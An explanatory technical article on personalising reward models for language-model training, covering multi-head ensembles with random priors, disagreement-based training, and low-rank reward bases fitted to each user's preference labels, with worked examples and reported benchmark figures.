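# Multi-head reward models and few-shot reweighting of heads to fit a user

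## Why one set of preference labels can support several reward functions

A reward model is a neural network that scores responses to a prompt. Developers train it to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. They then use the scores to train an AI assistant (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or to pick the best of several replies the assistant drafts. Most reward models produce one score per response, which is used for every user. A multi-head reward model produces many scores, each from a small output network called a head, and a few preference labels from a new user are used to set how much each head counts for that person.

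Reweighting heads to fit a user can only work if the same preference labels are compatible with more than one reward function. They usually are, because the labelers may disagree with each other or the labels may leave some cases undecided. These two reasons are easy to confuse.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers collect the training data as preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response somebody chose. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) attributes the format's appeal to people finding it much easier to compare two answers than to give either one a calibrated score.

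To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

In this formula, r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 labels in 100 will favour A. A difference of 3 gives about 95 in 100, and a difference of 0 gives 50 in 100.

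Only the difference between the two responses' scores matters, so adding 10 to both gives a different reward function that predicts the same preferences. Such shifts do cause problems when several models are combined. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the median of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own zero for each prompt. They add a small penalty during training that pulls the scores of each pair towards a common zero.

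Training adjusts the network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under the formula. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, the training loss measures the gap between the share of labels that favoured A and the share the model predicts. So the model is fitting shares, and a share of 73% could arise in two ways. Everyone could waver and pick A 73% of the time, or nobody could waver and 73% of people could firmly prefer A. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) uses the second explanation to motivate its method, since the Bradley–Terry formula is mathematically equivalent to a population of people who each choose deterministically, with personal offsets added to the two scores.

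### Labellers who disagree

Suppose 100 people each see a formal and a casual reply to the same request, and 50 always choose the formal one while 50 always choose the casual one. If d is the formal reply's score minus the casual reply's, the average loss is −½ log sigmoid(d) − ½ log sigmoid(−d), which is smallest at d = 0. The best single reward model therefore gives each reply a 50% chance of being chosen, even though each person's choice is perfectly predictable. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon et al., 2026) also uses formal and casual replies to show how a shared reward model fails both kinds of user. A 60/40 split in favor of the formal reply is arguably worse for the minority. The loss is then smallest at d ≈ 0.41, so a system that picks the higher-scoring reply always picks the formal one, and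 40 people get the wrong register every time.

Two reward functions, one with d = +3 and one with d = −3, would describe these 100 people far better. But on the pooled labels (labels from many people mixed together, with no record of who gave which), each has an average loss of about 1.55, compared with 0.69 for the function with d = 0. Each also predicts only 50 of the 100 labels correctly. Ordinary training therefore doesn't push a head to favor either option in an evenly split pair, so getting heads to do this requires an additional method.

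In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels in two data sets that several people had annotated. Excluding cases with only ties or slight preferences, annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In the samples the researchers read, length was the most frequent cause. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Outright errors contributed to only 14% and 24% of the sampled disagreements. Mixing data sets adds further disagreement because different sources reward different things. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), votes from general chatbot-arena data do not seem to favour polite models the way other preference data sets do.

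The zero in the worked example is also an idealisation. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on both data sets and found that the models favoured one response on contested pairs about as decisively as on pairs where annotators agreed, so a single model still fails to serve both groups. The models did this even when every individual label went into training. The result is less surprising when developers first reduce the labels to a majority vote, since a 60/40 split then enters the training data as 100/0. Another likely cause is that a network trained on contradictory labels learns to rely on other features. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that in early experiments, reward models tended to pick up spurious cues such as text format after pairs with opposite preferences were mixed into the training data.

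With more than two possible responses, the compromise follows a voting rule called Borda count, which ranks each response by its average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for a single Bradley–Terry model given unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that this rule tends to favour responses that no group strongly minds over responses that some people love and others hate, which can mean favouring bland ones. The rule can also rank responses that a minority needs too low. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them have no use for information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot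 less likely to provide it, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

### Cases the labels leave undecided

Now suppose that one careful person who likes formal answers gave all the labels, and that the formal answer in every pair happened to be the longer one. A reward function for formality fits every label, and so does a reward function for length. Although there was no disagreement between labelers, the two functions rank a short formal answer and a long casual one in opposite orders.

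Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, measured how much reward models trained on the same real preference data can differ. For each task and model size, they pretrained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The 25 were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the same source. For the largest size on a dialogue task, accuracy was 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when the models picked the best of 16 new outputs, two models from different pretraining runs chose differently more than half the time. Some of these disagreements must be near-ties, but near-ties would not explain why models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen outputs significantly lower than the model that had picked them.

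Reward models trained on the same labels can differ even when they start from the same pretrained network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten such models, all built from Gemma-2B. The variance of their scores for an identical prompt and response averaged above 4 in every test category, and constant shifts between the models could not account for it. On data similar to the training data, however, the disagreement seems small. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), five models predicted preferences on 37,614 held-out pairs, and the variance of their predicted probabilities exceeded 0.02 (a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points) on only 8.93% of them.

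*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that an anonymous 50/50 split in preference labels is equally consistent with a lasting division between two camps, with people who all waver, and with people who have no preference and pick at random because they have to answer. No statistical test on such labels can tell these cases apart, however many labels there are. Asking each person the same question twice identifies the two-camps case, because in that case two different people disagree half the time but nobody contradicts themselves. In the other two cases, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, and an option to abstain then separates wavering from having no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels have no underlying preference behind them.

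The right response depends on which case it is. Noise calls for averaging, and a lasting division calls for treating people differently.

### What averaging does to a set of heads

An ensemble is a set of models that make predictions on the same input. Training an ensemble of full reward models takes a lot of compute, so multi-head designs share one large network, the backbone, across all the heads. The backbone turns the prompt and response into a vector of features, and each head converts that vector into its own complete reward score. The simplest way to use the heads is the uniform ensemble, which averages their scores with equal weights.

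Averaging heads works very well when their errors are independent. Suppose the true difference in reward between two responses is 1, and each head estimates it with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 2. A single head then ranks the pair correctly about 69% of the time. Averaging 25 such heads reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.4 and ranks the pair correctly more than 99% of the time.

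The arithmetic no longer holds if the heads share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models were more robust than single models, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs. But assistants tuned for helpfulness with these ensembles still overused formulaic answer formats, because every member scored those formats too highly.

If the heads represent different preferences, averaging them can do harm. A head with d = +3 and a head with d = −3 would each serve half the users almost perfectly, but their uniform average is zero, the same coin flip that the single reward model gave. Adding more heads of both types only makes the average more reliably zero.

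Lee, Williams and colleagues tested a version of this with simulated labellers. Each labeller split a square of points with a different random straight line, and the researchers trained an ensemble on the conflicting labels. The average prediction was close to the consensus, but individual heads learned distinct boundaries. As the researchers made the heads more diverse, the best-matching head agreed more closely with a labeller held back from training. They report a similar pattern in a full-sized reward model on RewardBench, a suite of tests for reward models. The uniform ensemble scored 87.1%, below the 88.4% of the original single-score model, while the best individual heads reached 91.8%. The researchers picked those heads using the test answers, so some of that gap is luck, and 91.8% is an upper limit on what choosing one head could achieve.

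### Keeping the heads apart

The proposal is therefore to train many heads on the pooled labels, keep them different from one another, and leave open how to combine them until a new user arrives. That person labels a few comparisons, and the heads that agree with those labels get more weight in the average. Lee, Williams and colleagues call their version Hypothesis Reweighting, or HyRe, and set the weights with a Bayesian-style update. The user's labels help identify which of several possible readings holds for this person, which the pooled data alone could not do. A related family of methods, which includes the work of Lee, Kweon and colleagues, starts instead from labels grouped by person and learns a small set of shared reward functions to mix.

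Reweighting the heads of a shared reward model to fit a user takes one forward pass over the labelled examples. With 100 heads, a user's whole profile is 100 numbers. In the 2B model of Lee, Williams and colleagues, the heads add 550,000 parameters, or 0.03%, and increase time and memory use by less than 1%. Fine-tuning a reward model for each user takes hundreds of gradient steps, risks overwriting what the model learned earlier, and leaves a separate set of parameters to store. A Gemma-2B reward model takes up about 9.34 GB on disk, according to *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, so full copies for a thousand users would need more than 9 terabytes. Small per-user adapters would need less storage but would still have to be trained.

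Reweighting is limited because it can only mix heads that already exist. Using a collection of human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, Lee, Williams and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the entire helpfulness training set. It reached 73.0% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68.4% for the reweighted ensemble, but its accuracy on harmlessness fell to 32.6%, while the ensemble's stayed at 51.2%. In a test on medical images, reweighting beat fine-tuning with four or eight labelled examples, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number of examples increased.

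## Training heads that disagree on pooled, anonymous labels

Reweighting adds no new heads, so its results depend on what the existing heads learn in training. Each head has to fit the labels but also differ from the others, even though they all train on the same labels and read the same features from the same backbone. Lee, Williams and colleagues make the heads differ by adding a fixed random function to each one before training starts.

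### A hundred heads on one backbone

Their design, the shared-base ensemble, starts from an existing reward model, for example one built on Google's Gemma-2B language model. Two small networks read the backbone's feature vector, and each outputs 100 numbers, one per head. The weights of one network, the random prior, stay frozen at their random starting values. Training adjusts the weights of the other. Head i's score for a response with features x is the sum of the two outputs:

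score_i(x) = prior_i(x) + learned_i(x)

By default, each small network has one hidden layer of 128 units, which is why 100 heads add so few parameters. Gemma-2B's feature vector has 2,048 entries, so each network uses about 262,000 parameters to map the features to its hidden layer and about 13,000 more to turn the 128 hidden units into 100 scores. Two such networks have roughly the 550,000 parameters that the paper reports, half of which never change. Each head has only 129 trainable parameters of its own (128 weights and an offset), which it applies to hidden units shared by all 100 heads.

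For every labelled comparison, each head computes its own Bradley–Terry loss, and training reduces the total:

total loss = loss(head 1) + loss(head 2) + … + loss(head 100)

The training loss is the sum of a separate loss for each head, so each head has to fit all the labels by itself. If the loss depended only on the average of the heads' scores, one head could be badly off as long as another was off in the opposite direction. The summed loss doesn't push heads apart or assign any head to a particular group of labellers.

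Lee, Williams and colleagues trained their reward-model heads on UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, for 5,000 steps of 16 comparisons each. Those 80,000 comparisons seem to be about a quarter of one pass, since they report a training set of more than 300,000 in their main experiment.

### How a frozen random function keeps heads apart

Without the priors, the heads are expected to collapse to nearly the same function, even on inputs unlike the training data, in which case 100 heads are no better than one.

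The labeller whose preferred formal answer is also the longer one in every pair illustrates why. Suppose each head scores a response as a × formality + b × length, and the formal answer is one unit higher on both. The scores then differ by a + b, and the labels can determine only this sum. If the labels fix it at 2, each head predicts that 88% of labels will favour the formal answer.

Without a prior, every head starts near a = 0, b = 0. The two features always go together in training, so each step changes a and b by the same amount, and every head ends near a = 1, b = 1. The heads therefore agree on the training pairs. They also agree when comparing a short formal answer with a long casual one, because the difference in score is a − b, which is roughly zero for every head.

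If one head has a prior of a = 4, b = 0 and another has a prior of a = 0, b = 4, both start with a sum of 4, so training subtracts 1 from each coefficient. One head ends at a = 3, b = −1 and the other at a = −1, b = 3. Both still predict a difference of 2 on every training pair. For the short formal answer against the long casual one, they predict differences of +4 and −4, so they score opposite answers higher, each with 98% confidence.

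Both heads fit the labels equally well, and in that sense Lee, Williams and colleagues treat heads as plausible interpretations of the training data. A new user's choice between a short formal answer and a long casual one would show which head suits them. But the two heads differ only because of the random draw, and how much they disagree depends on how large the developer makes the priors. The logic should still apply to real heads, although training won't preserve their priors this cleanly, because real heads aren't linear in two features and the features can shift during fine-tuning.

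It also matches the paper's result on a toy problem. Lee, Williams and colleagues fitted 100 regression models to seven training inputs, then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the main ways a set of predictions varies. The models' predictions varied in separate local stretches of the input while staying smooth and close to the training data. The researchers also expect heads on real tasks to make nearly identical predictions on the training data, and hope they will vary elsewhere.

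### The epinet, an ensemble with a dial

Lee, Williams and colleagues also test the epinet, a design from Ian Osband and colleagues that replaces the fixed list of heads with a continuous family:

score(z, x) = base(x) + v × frozen(x) · z + trainable(z, φ(x), x) · z

Here base(x) is an ordinary score from the main network, and φ(x) stands for that network's internal features. The index vector z is a list of ten random numbers in these experiments. The frozen random network also outputs ten numbers for each input, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The trainable network's output is combined with z in the same way, but that network also takes z as an input. The prior scale v sets how much weight the frozen random network's term gets.

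Choosing the index z selects a member of the ensemble. For example, if the lists have two entries, v is 1 and the frozen network outputs (0.5, −1) for a response, then z = (1, 0) raises the score by 0.5 and z = (0, 1) lowers it by 1. The trainable part learns to correct for these shifts on labelled data, whatever the index, but the shifts remain where the labels don't teach it to correct them.

To get 100 heads, a developer draws 100 index vectors, and drawing more adds heads without adding parameters. For reweighting, the developer would have to store the vectors, because each of a user's weights applies to the head from one particular vector. The heads contain less randomness than their number suggests, though, because every frozen contribution is a mixture of the same ten random functions.

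Neither compact design is clearly better. Lee, Williams and colleagues compared them with 100 separately trained networks on three regression data sets, using test inputs from the extremes of the range and weighting all members equally. The epinet had the lowest error on one data set (0.140, compared with 0.151 for the shared-base ensemble and 0.166 for the separate networks). The separate networks had the lowest error on the other two, and on one of these their error was clearly lower than the shared-base ensemble's (0.451 compared with 0.532). For reward models, they used the shared-base ensemble.

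### Training heads to disagree

Random priors keep heads different without measuring whether they disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method that puts disagreement directly into the loss. Its running example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds both get every training label right, but the label of a single photograph of a cow in a desert would distinguish them.

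DivDis trains several heads on a shared backbone, and each head fits the labelled source examples, here the cows on grass and camels on sand. Training also uses unlabelled examples from the target setting, where the model will be used. On those examples, it minimises the mutual information between every pair of heads, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's.

Training heads to give statistically independent answers encourages them to rely on different features. A loss that only rewarded disagreement could produce two heads that always give opposite answers but both rely on the background. Suppose two heads each answer "cow" for half of the unlabelled photographs. Their mutual information is about 0.69 nats whether they always agree or always give opposite answers, because in both cases one head's answer reveals the other's. It is zero only when their answers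 are independent.

There is another cheap way to reach zero, which is to call everything a cow. An optional term therefore keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix. The full loss is:

total loss = Σ fit(i) + λ₁ Σ mutual information(i, j) + λ₂ Σ balance(i)

The first and last sums run over heads, the middle sum runs over pairs of heads, and the developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂. After training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled examples by how far the heads' predictions differ. The examples with the largest differences are then labelled, and DivDis keeps only the most accurate head. Most of the experiments use two heads and 16 labels. On data where the misleading feature matched the label every time, DivDis with four target labels outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

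In a two-dimensional test, Lee, Yao and Finn put labelled points in two opposite quadrants of a plane and unlabelled points in all four. Twenty linear heads then spread across the whole range of lines that fit the labels. This is close to ideal for reweighting, since the heads covered the possibilities that the labels left open. Lee, Yao and Finn note that the heads will not become diverse if only one function fits the training labels well. The same limit applies to random priors.

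Training a reward model with DivDis requires examples from the target setting. The examples don't need labels, so they may be easy to collect, but a company training a chatbot's reward model doesn't yet know which users and topics will matter. A random prior requires no target examples in advance, but the heads may differ in ways no user cares about.

### The case for random priors over repulsion

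Lee, Williams and colleagues give a different reason for preferring random priors. They argue that "repulsion", their term for any loss term that pushes heads apart, can outweigh the labels in training and leave the heads diverse but inaccurate. Random priors add no competing loss term, and the developer can adjust how diverse the heads are by changing the scale of the priors.

The worry is reasonable, since any weight on the middle sum in the DivDis loss lets a head trade some accuracy for independence. But the evidence is weak, because they cite early experiments without reporting figures and describe DivDis as maximising mutual information, when it minimises it.

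The only numerical comparison is on Camelyon17, a medical-image benchmark. A repulsion method by Damien Teney and colleagues reached 73.6% accuracy, against 71.5% for the random-prior ensemble with equal weights and 70.3% for an ordinary model. The reported spreads are between 3 and 7 points, so these results don't establish that repulsion is better, though they give no evidence that it fails. Reweighting the random-prior ensemble using labels from the target data raised its accuracy to 75.2%.

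Random priors can also make heads inaccurate. If the priors are large, the trainable part has to learn large corrections, which it may fail to learn with only 129 numbers per head and a short training run. So the developer still has to trade accuracy against diversity, now by choosing the scale of the priors.

### What anonymous labels cannot put into a head

The heads described so far differ because the labels don't fully determine what they should learn. Personalisation requires heads that differ in the ways people differ. Lee, Williams and colleagues hypothesise that a diverse ensemble can recover a rich set of sharp "annotator" functions from aggregate data. But when labels are anonymous, we can't tell whether disagreement comes from groups with stable preferences or from random choice.

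Suppose each person answers two comparisons, each between a formal and a casual reply. If half the people always prefer formal replies and the other half always prefer casual ones, half will choose formal both times and half will choose casual both times. If everyone picks at random, half will choose one of each on average.

If each person answers only one question and the names are removed, every label in both populations is formal with probability ½, independently of the others. Any particular list of n labels then has probability (½)ⁿ in either population, so the two data sets follow the same distribution. A training procedure has only the labels and its own random priors, so it must produce the same distribution of heads from both. A procedure that produced one head for each camp in the population with two camps would therefore produce the same two heads in the population with none.

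The same problem arises with uneven splits. Saravanan and colleagues code the two choices as +1 and −1, write μ for the average label, and define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance between people's own average answers. If everyone has a strict preference on each occasion, anonymous labels determine μ but allow τ to be anything from 0 to 1 − μ². For a 70/30 split, μ is 0.4, so τ can be anything from 0 to 0.84. It is 0 if each person chooses the majority option 70% of the time, and 0.84 if 70% of people always choose that option and the other 30% never do.

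Repeated questions close this gap, because τ/2 equals the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves. With 70/30 camps, two different people disagree 42% of the time and nobody disagrees with themselves, which gives the correct value of τ = 0.84.

Sorting comparisons into those that call for averaging, for personalisation or for asking again can take many labels. Saravanan and colleagues prove a guarantee for this sorting, but at a margin of 0.15 and 95% confidence it requires about 6,800 repeated pairs of labels and 27,000 anonymous labels for a single comparison. Such guarantees are conservative, and the paper's simulations used at most 64 repeated pairs, alongside 512 anonymous labels. That is still far more than the one label, or handful of labels, that a comparison gets in a typical preference data set. In practice, one has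 to connect a person's answers across different comparisons, which requires knowing which answers came from the same person.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) states that nobody can learn even the average reward over types of user from anonymous labels. For example, suppose 60% of people favour reply A by 2 points and 40% favour reply B by 4. On average, people favour B by 0.4 points, yet the Bradley–Terry formula gives A about 53.6% of the labels. A would get the same share if everyone favoured it by about 0.14 points, so the labels can't show which reply people favour on average.

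Their results also suggest that pairing each label with another from the same user is enough for an approximate correction to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the assistant on preference labels without a separate reward model. A richer answer format may also help. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that two-way choices can make groups with different preferences impossible to tell apart and propose three-way answers or other added feedback.

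Suppose the pool contains many comparisons between formal and casual responses, with labels split evenly. The summed loss then pulls every head towards a score difference of zero, just as ordinary training does with a single reward model. Fully trained heads should therefore agree with each other on the tastes over which labellers disagree most often, even though the training data cover those tastes best. The heads have more room to differ on tastes that rarely come up or that always appear together with something else. A user with one of those tastes may find a matching head, but a user on one side of a common, evenly split disagreement may not, unless training stops before it has removed the priors' influence.

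### The simulated labellers

Lee, Williams and colleagues offer evidence that individual heads can resemble individual labellers in the simulation with conflicting straight-line boundaries. Each simulated labeller marks a point (x₁, x₂) as positive when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0, with w₁ and w₂ drawn for each labeller from a normal distribution centred on zero. A larger prior scale made the individual heads' boundaries sharper.

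Because the draws are symmetric around zero, half of all possible labellers would call any given point positive. With a large crowd and one label per labeller, the pooled labels would be coin flips at every point. With a small crowd in which each labeller marks many points, the share of positive labels varies across the square, and the heads can fit that pattern. But the pattern reflects which labellers happened to be in the pool and contains no information about a new one.

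Chance alone would be enough to explain why more diverse heads agree better with a held-out labeller. If 100 untrained heads and a new labeller were each a random line through the origin with a random positive side, the head closest in direction to the labeller would typically be about 1.8 degrees away. On points spread evenly around the origin, that head would agree with the labeller about 99% of the time. A control run that trained the same heads on random labels would separate this effect from real learning, but the paper doesn't report one.

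Random heads match new labellers much less well in higher dimensions. With 128 dimensions, the width of the hidden layer in the default heads, the best of 100 random directions would agree with a new random labeller on only about 57% of points. A reward model could do much better if people differ along a few directions and the heads happen to vary along the same ones. The two-dimensional simulation can't show whether these conditions hold, so it is a weak reply to the anonymous-label argument, although it does show that the priors can keep heads sharp when the labels conflict.

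### What the heads of a real reward model disagree about

The training data for the full-sized model may not contain any disagreement between people. By most descriptions, GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, produced the ratings in UltraFeedback. Lee, Williams and colleagues name the data set but don't discuss its labeller. If those descriptions are right, the ratings all come from one model, and the differences among the heads must come from the random priors and from questions that the ratings don't settle.

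The heads of a 100-head Gemma-2B ensemble varied widely on 21 subsets of RewardBench, a benchmark that marks one response in each pair as better. On average, a head's choice differed from the whole ensemble's on 18.9% of comparisons. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst heads averaged 73.2 percentage points.

Since no head can score above 100%, the gap also puts a ceiling on the worst head. A gap of 73.2 points means that the worst head got at most 26.8% right. A selection of the subsets, with that ceiling worked out for each:

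| Subset | Average disagreement with the ensemble | Gap between best and worst head | Ceiling on the worst head's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, offensive requests | 14.6% | 100.0 points | 0.0% |
| Math-PRM (mathematics) | 16.2% | 96.6 points | 3.4% |
| HumanEval, Go code | 15.9% | 88.4 points | 11.6% |
| HumanEval, Java code | 13.0% | 84.2 points | 15.8% |
| AlpacaEval, easy | 17.3% | 67.0 points | 33.0% |
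| LLMBar, natural | 20.6% | 49.0 points | 51.0% |
| Average of all 21 | 18.9% | 73.2 points | 26.8% |

In 19 of the 21 subsets, at least one head scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Chance variation is too small to explain this. If 100 heads all guessed on 100 comparisons, the best and worst would typically score about 25 points apart.

On the offensive-request subset, one head got 100% and another got 0%. This could conceivably be a difference in values. The benchmark counts refusing as correct, but some users prefer an assistant that complies. A head that always scores compliance higher would represent those users faithfully and still get 0%.

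That defence doesn't work for code or mathematics. Lee, Williams and colleagues themselves describe correctness in the code tasks as objective, and a head that picks the worse Java program at least 84% of the time is wrong for every user who wants working code. The head may consistently score something else, such as length or layout, that happens to go with the wrong answers in a subset. As in the formality-and-length example, the training labels don't separate the two readings, but here one of them is a mistake. A head can therefore fit those labels about as well as the other heads do and still be wrong.

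Such heads are probably a minority. On the Java subset, the average head disagreed with the ensemble on only 13% of comparisons, so not many heads can disagree with it on most comparisons. Weighting all heads equally mostly masks their effect. They make personalisation harder, because a new user's labels are needed both to rule out heads that are wrong for everyone and to find heads that suit that user. On a benchmark with correct answers, the whole gain from reweighting could come from ruling out bad heads.

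## Learning shared reward functions from labels grouped by person

If the data record who gave each label, one person's answers to different comparisons can be grouped. A model can then learn reward functions that vary in the same ways people's preferences do.

### One head per annotator

The most direct way to use this information is to give every annotator a head. Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did this in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022) for tasks such as detecting hate speech and emotion in text. The heads share one text encoder, but each head trains only on its own annotator's labels. If half the annotators prefer formal writing and the other half prefer casual writing, half the heads learn each preference.

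A new person has no head, though, because none of the training labels came from them. The model can average the existing heads, but the method has no step for finding which annotators the new person resembles.

Separate heads also need many labels per person. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses feature vectors of 4,096 numbers, so even the simplest head would have 4,096 weights. One of its data sets is PRISM, in which people rated chatbot replies. Setting aside half of each person's conversations for testing left fewer than four comparisons per person for training.

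### From separate heads to a shared basis

Write e(x,y) for the features that the backbone computes from prompt x and response y. A linear head for person u is a list of weights v_u, one per feature, and the reward is the sum of features times weights:

r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)ᵀ v_u

For 1,000 people and 4,096 features, that makes about 4.1 million numbers to learn.

Now suppose that people's tastes vary in only a few ways, so that every v_u is a mixture of the same K lists of weights. Put those K lists side by side as the columns of a matrix V, and let w_u hold person u's K mixing weights. Then v_u = V w_u, and the reward becomes

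r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)ᵀ V w_u

In this low-rank form, multiplying the features by V gives K scores, one from each shared reward function, and w_u sets how much each score counts for this person. The shared functions are the reward basis, and the entries of w_u are the user weights. With K = 8, the model needs 32,768 numbers for V and 8,000 for the weights of the 1,000 people, together about 1% of the original total. Everyone's labels help train V, so only the eight weights have to be learned from one person's answers.

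Suppose the basis consists of a formality score and a brevity score, which are the same for every person, and reply A scores 2 higher than reply B on formality but 1 lower on brevity. Someone with weights (1, 0) has a reward difference of 2 and chooses A 88% of the time. The difference is 0.5 for someone with weights (0.5, 0.5), who chooses A 62% of the time, and −1 for someone with weights (0, 1), who chooses A 27% of the time.

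The idea comes from recommender systems, which use the few ratings each person has given to fill in a large table of people and items. Bose and colleagues compute the basis scores from features because prompts and replies, unlike the films in a film service's catalogue, don't come from a fixed list. Using features lets them score text that nobody has rated.

### How LoRe trains the basis and fits a new user

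LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, keeps the backbone of an existing reward model frozen. It learns V and the weights of all the training users together, by minimising

Σ over users u of [ average over u's comparisons of −log sigmoid( r_u(chosen) − r_u(rejected) ) ]

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a separate reward for each user. Because the loss averages within each user before summing across users, someone with ten labels counts as much as someone with a thousand. Each user's weights must be non-negative and sum to one. Bose and colleagues choose the number of basis functions, between 2 and 50, by validation accuracy. They also describe versions that replace the linear map with a small network or fine-tune parts of the backbone, but their experiments use the linear version.

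To fit a new user, LoRe freezes V and minimises the same loss over that user's weights alone. This is much easier than training because there are only a few weights to find and the loss is convex in them, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

With very few labels, the fitted weights can still be extreme. Suppose a user has labelled one comparison, and the three basis functions score the chosen reply higher by 0.9, 1.0 and −0.5. The loss is smallest when the weighted difference is largest, so the best-fitting weights are (0, 1, 0). This gives no weight to the first function, even though it fits the label almost as well as the second. LoRe's objective for new users has no term that pulls the weights towards those of a typical user. Stopping the optimisation early would have a similar effect to such a term, but the method doesn't rely on it.

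### Preferring a point rather than a direction

PAL, by Daiwei Chen and colleagues, also mixes shared components, but its components are points. Each user has an ideal point in a space of responses, and a response scores higher the closer it lies to that point. Bose and colleagues describe a version in which the ideal point is a weighted average of a few learned prototypes, with weights that are again non-negative and sum to one. A small network maps both the response and the ideal point into the space where PAL measures the distance between them.

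If length is the only dimension and the prototypes are at 100 and 500 words, a user with equal weights has an ideal of 300 words and prefers a 300-word reply to one of 100 or 500. A reward linear in length can't express this, because if it scores 300 words above 100, it must also score 500 above 300. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because a backbone's features could already include something like "moderate length", which a linear reward could use.

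The two forms are closer than they look. If a and b are the positions of two responses and z is the user's ideal point, then under squared distance the difference in reward is

2(a − b)ᵀz − (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)

The user's point z appears only in the first term, which is linear in z, and the other term is the same for everyone. So once the positions are fixed, PAL's reward is a personal term linear in z plus a shared penalty on extreme responses.

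Another version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, so it can represent someone who wants formal replies about work and casual ones about films. It scores a response by multiplying the response's features with the ideal point, and Bose and colleagues show that this makes it a special case of the low-rank form. By their count, with ten components and 1,000 users, LoRe has about 51,000 trainable parameters and PAL has about 2.4 million, with nearly all of PAL's in its shared network.

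### Choosing which questions to ask

LoRe and PAL fit whatever labels a user has given. PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), chooses which comparisons the user labels. It uses the low-rank form with no constraint on the user weights, which may be negative or large.

Training is harder than fitting a new user because the basis and the weights are both unknown and are multiplied together. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the result varied a lot with the random starting point. They therefore arrange the labels in a table with a row for each user and a column for each comparison, and use singular value decomposition to find a low-rank table that approximates it. This gives starting values for the weights and the basis, which ordinary training then refines. The approach assumes that several people have labelled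 the same comparisons. LoRe can work without this overlap because the features link different comparisons.

For a new user, PReF alternates between asking a question and refitting the weights by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights. Each question is the comparison whose outcome the current answers leave most uncertain. The calculation uses a matrix H that records how much has been learned in each direction:

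H = Σ over past questions of p(1 − p) φφᵀ + βI

Here φ is the list of differences in basis scores between the two replies, p is the predicted probability of the user's choice, β is the penalty strength, and I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty about a new comparison is proportional to the square root of φᵀH⁻¹φ.

Suppose a user has answered four questions in which the two replies differed by one unit of formality and not at all in brevity, and chose the more formal reply twice. The estimated weight on formality is zero, and p is ½. With β = 0.1, the entry of H for formality is 4 × ¼ + 0.1 = 1.1, and the entry for brevity is 0.1. The uncertainty is about 3.2 for a pair that differs by one unit of brevity and 0.95 for a pair that differs by one unit of formality, so PReF next selects a pair that differs in brevity. PReF can also have an assistant write two replies that differ mainly along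 the uncertain direction, but this works only if the assistant can hit the intended scores.

Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a user's weights. Choosing the questions should help most at the start, when a random comparison may well repeat information the model already has. But this requires users who will answer a questionnaire, and many products collect only occasional ratings.

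### Weights that can reverse a preference

Allowing negative weights changes which users a basis can represent. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, each user's reward is a weighted average of the basis functions. When every basis function scores reply A above reply B, every such average does too, so the basis can't represent a user who prefers B. A negative weight removes this limit because it reverses a function's ranking of the replies.

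The difference is clearest with a single basis function. If weights must be non-negative and sum to one, every person's weight is 1, so everyone gets the same reward. Signed weights can still separate people who like what the function measures from people who dislike it.

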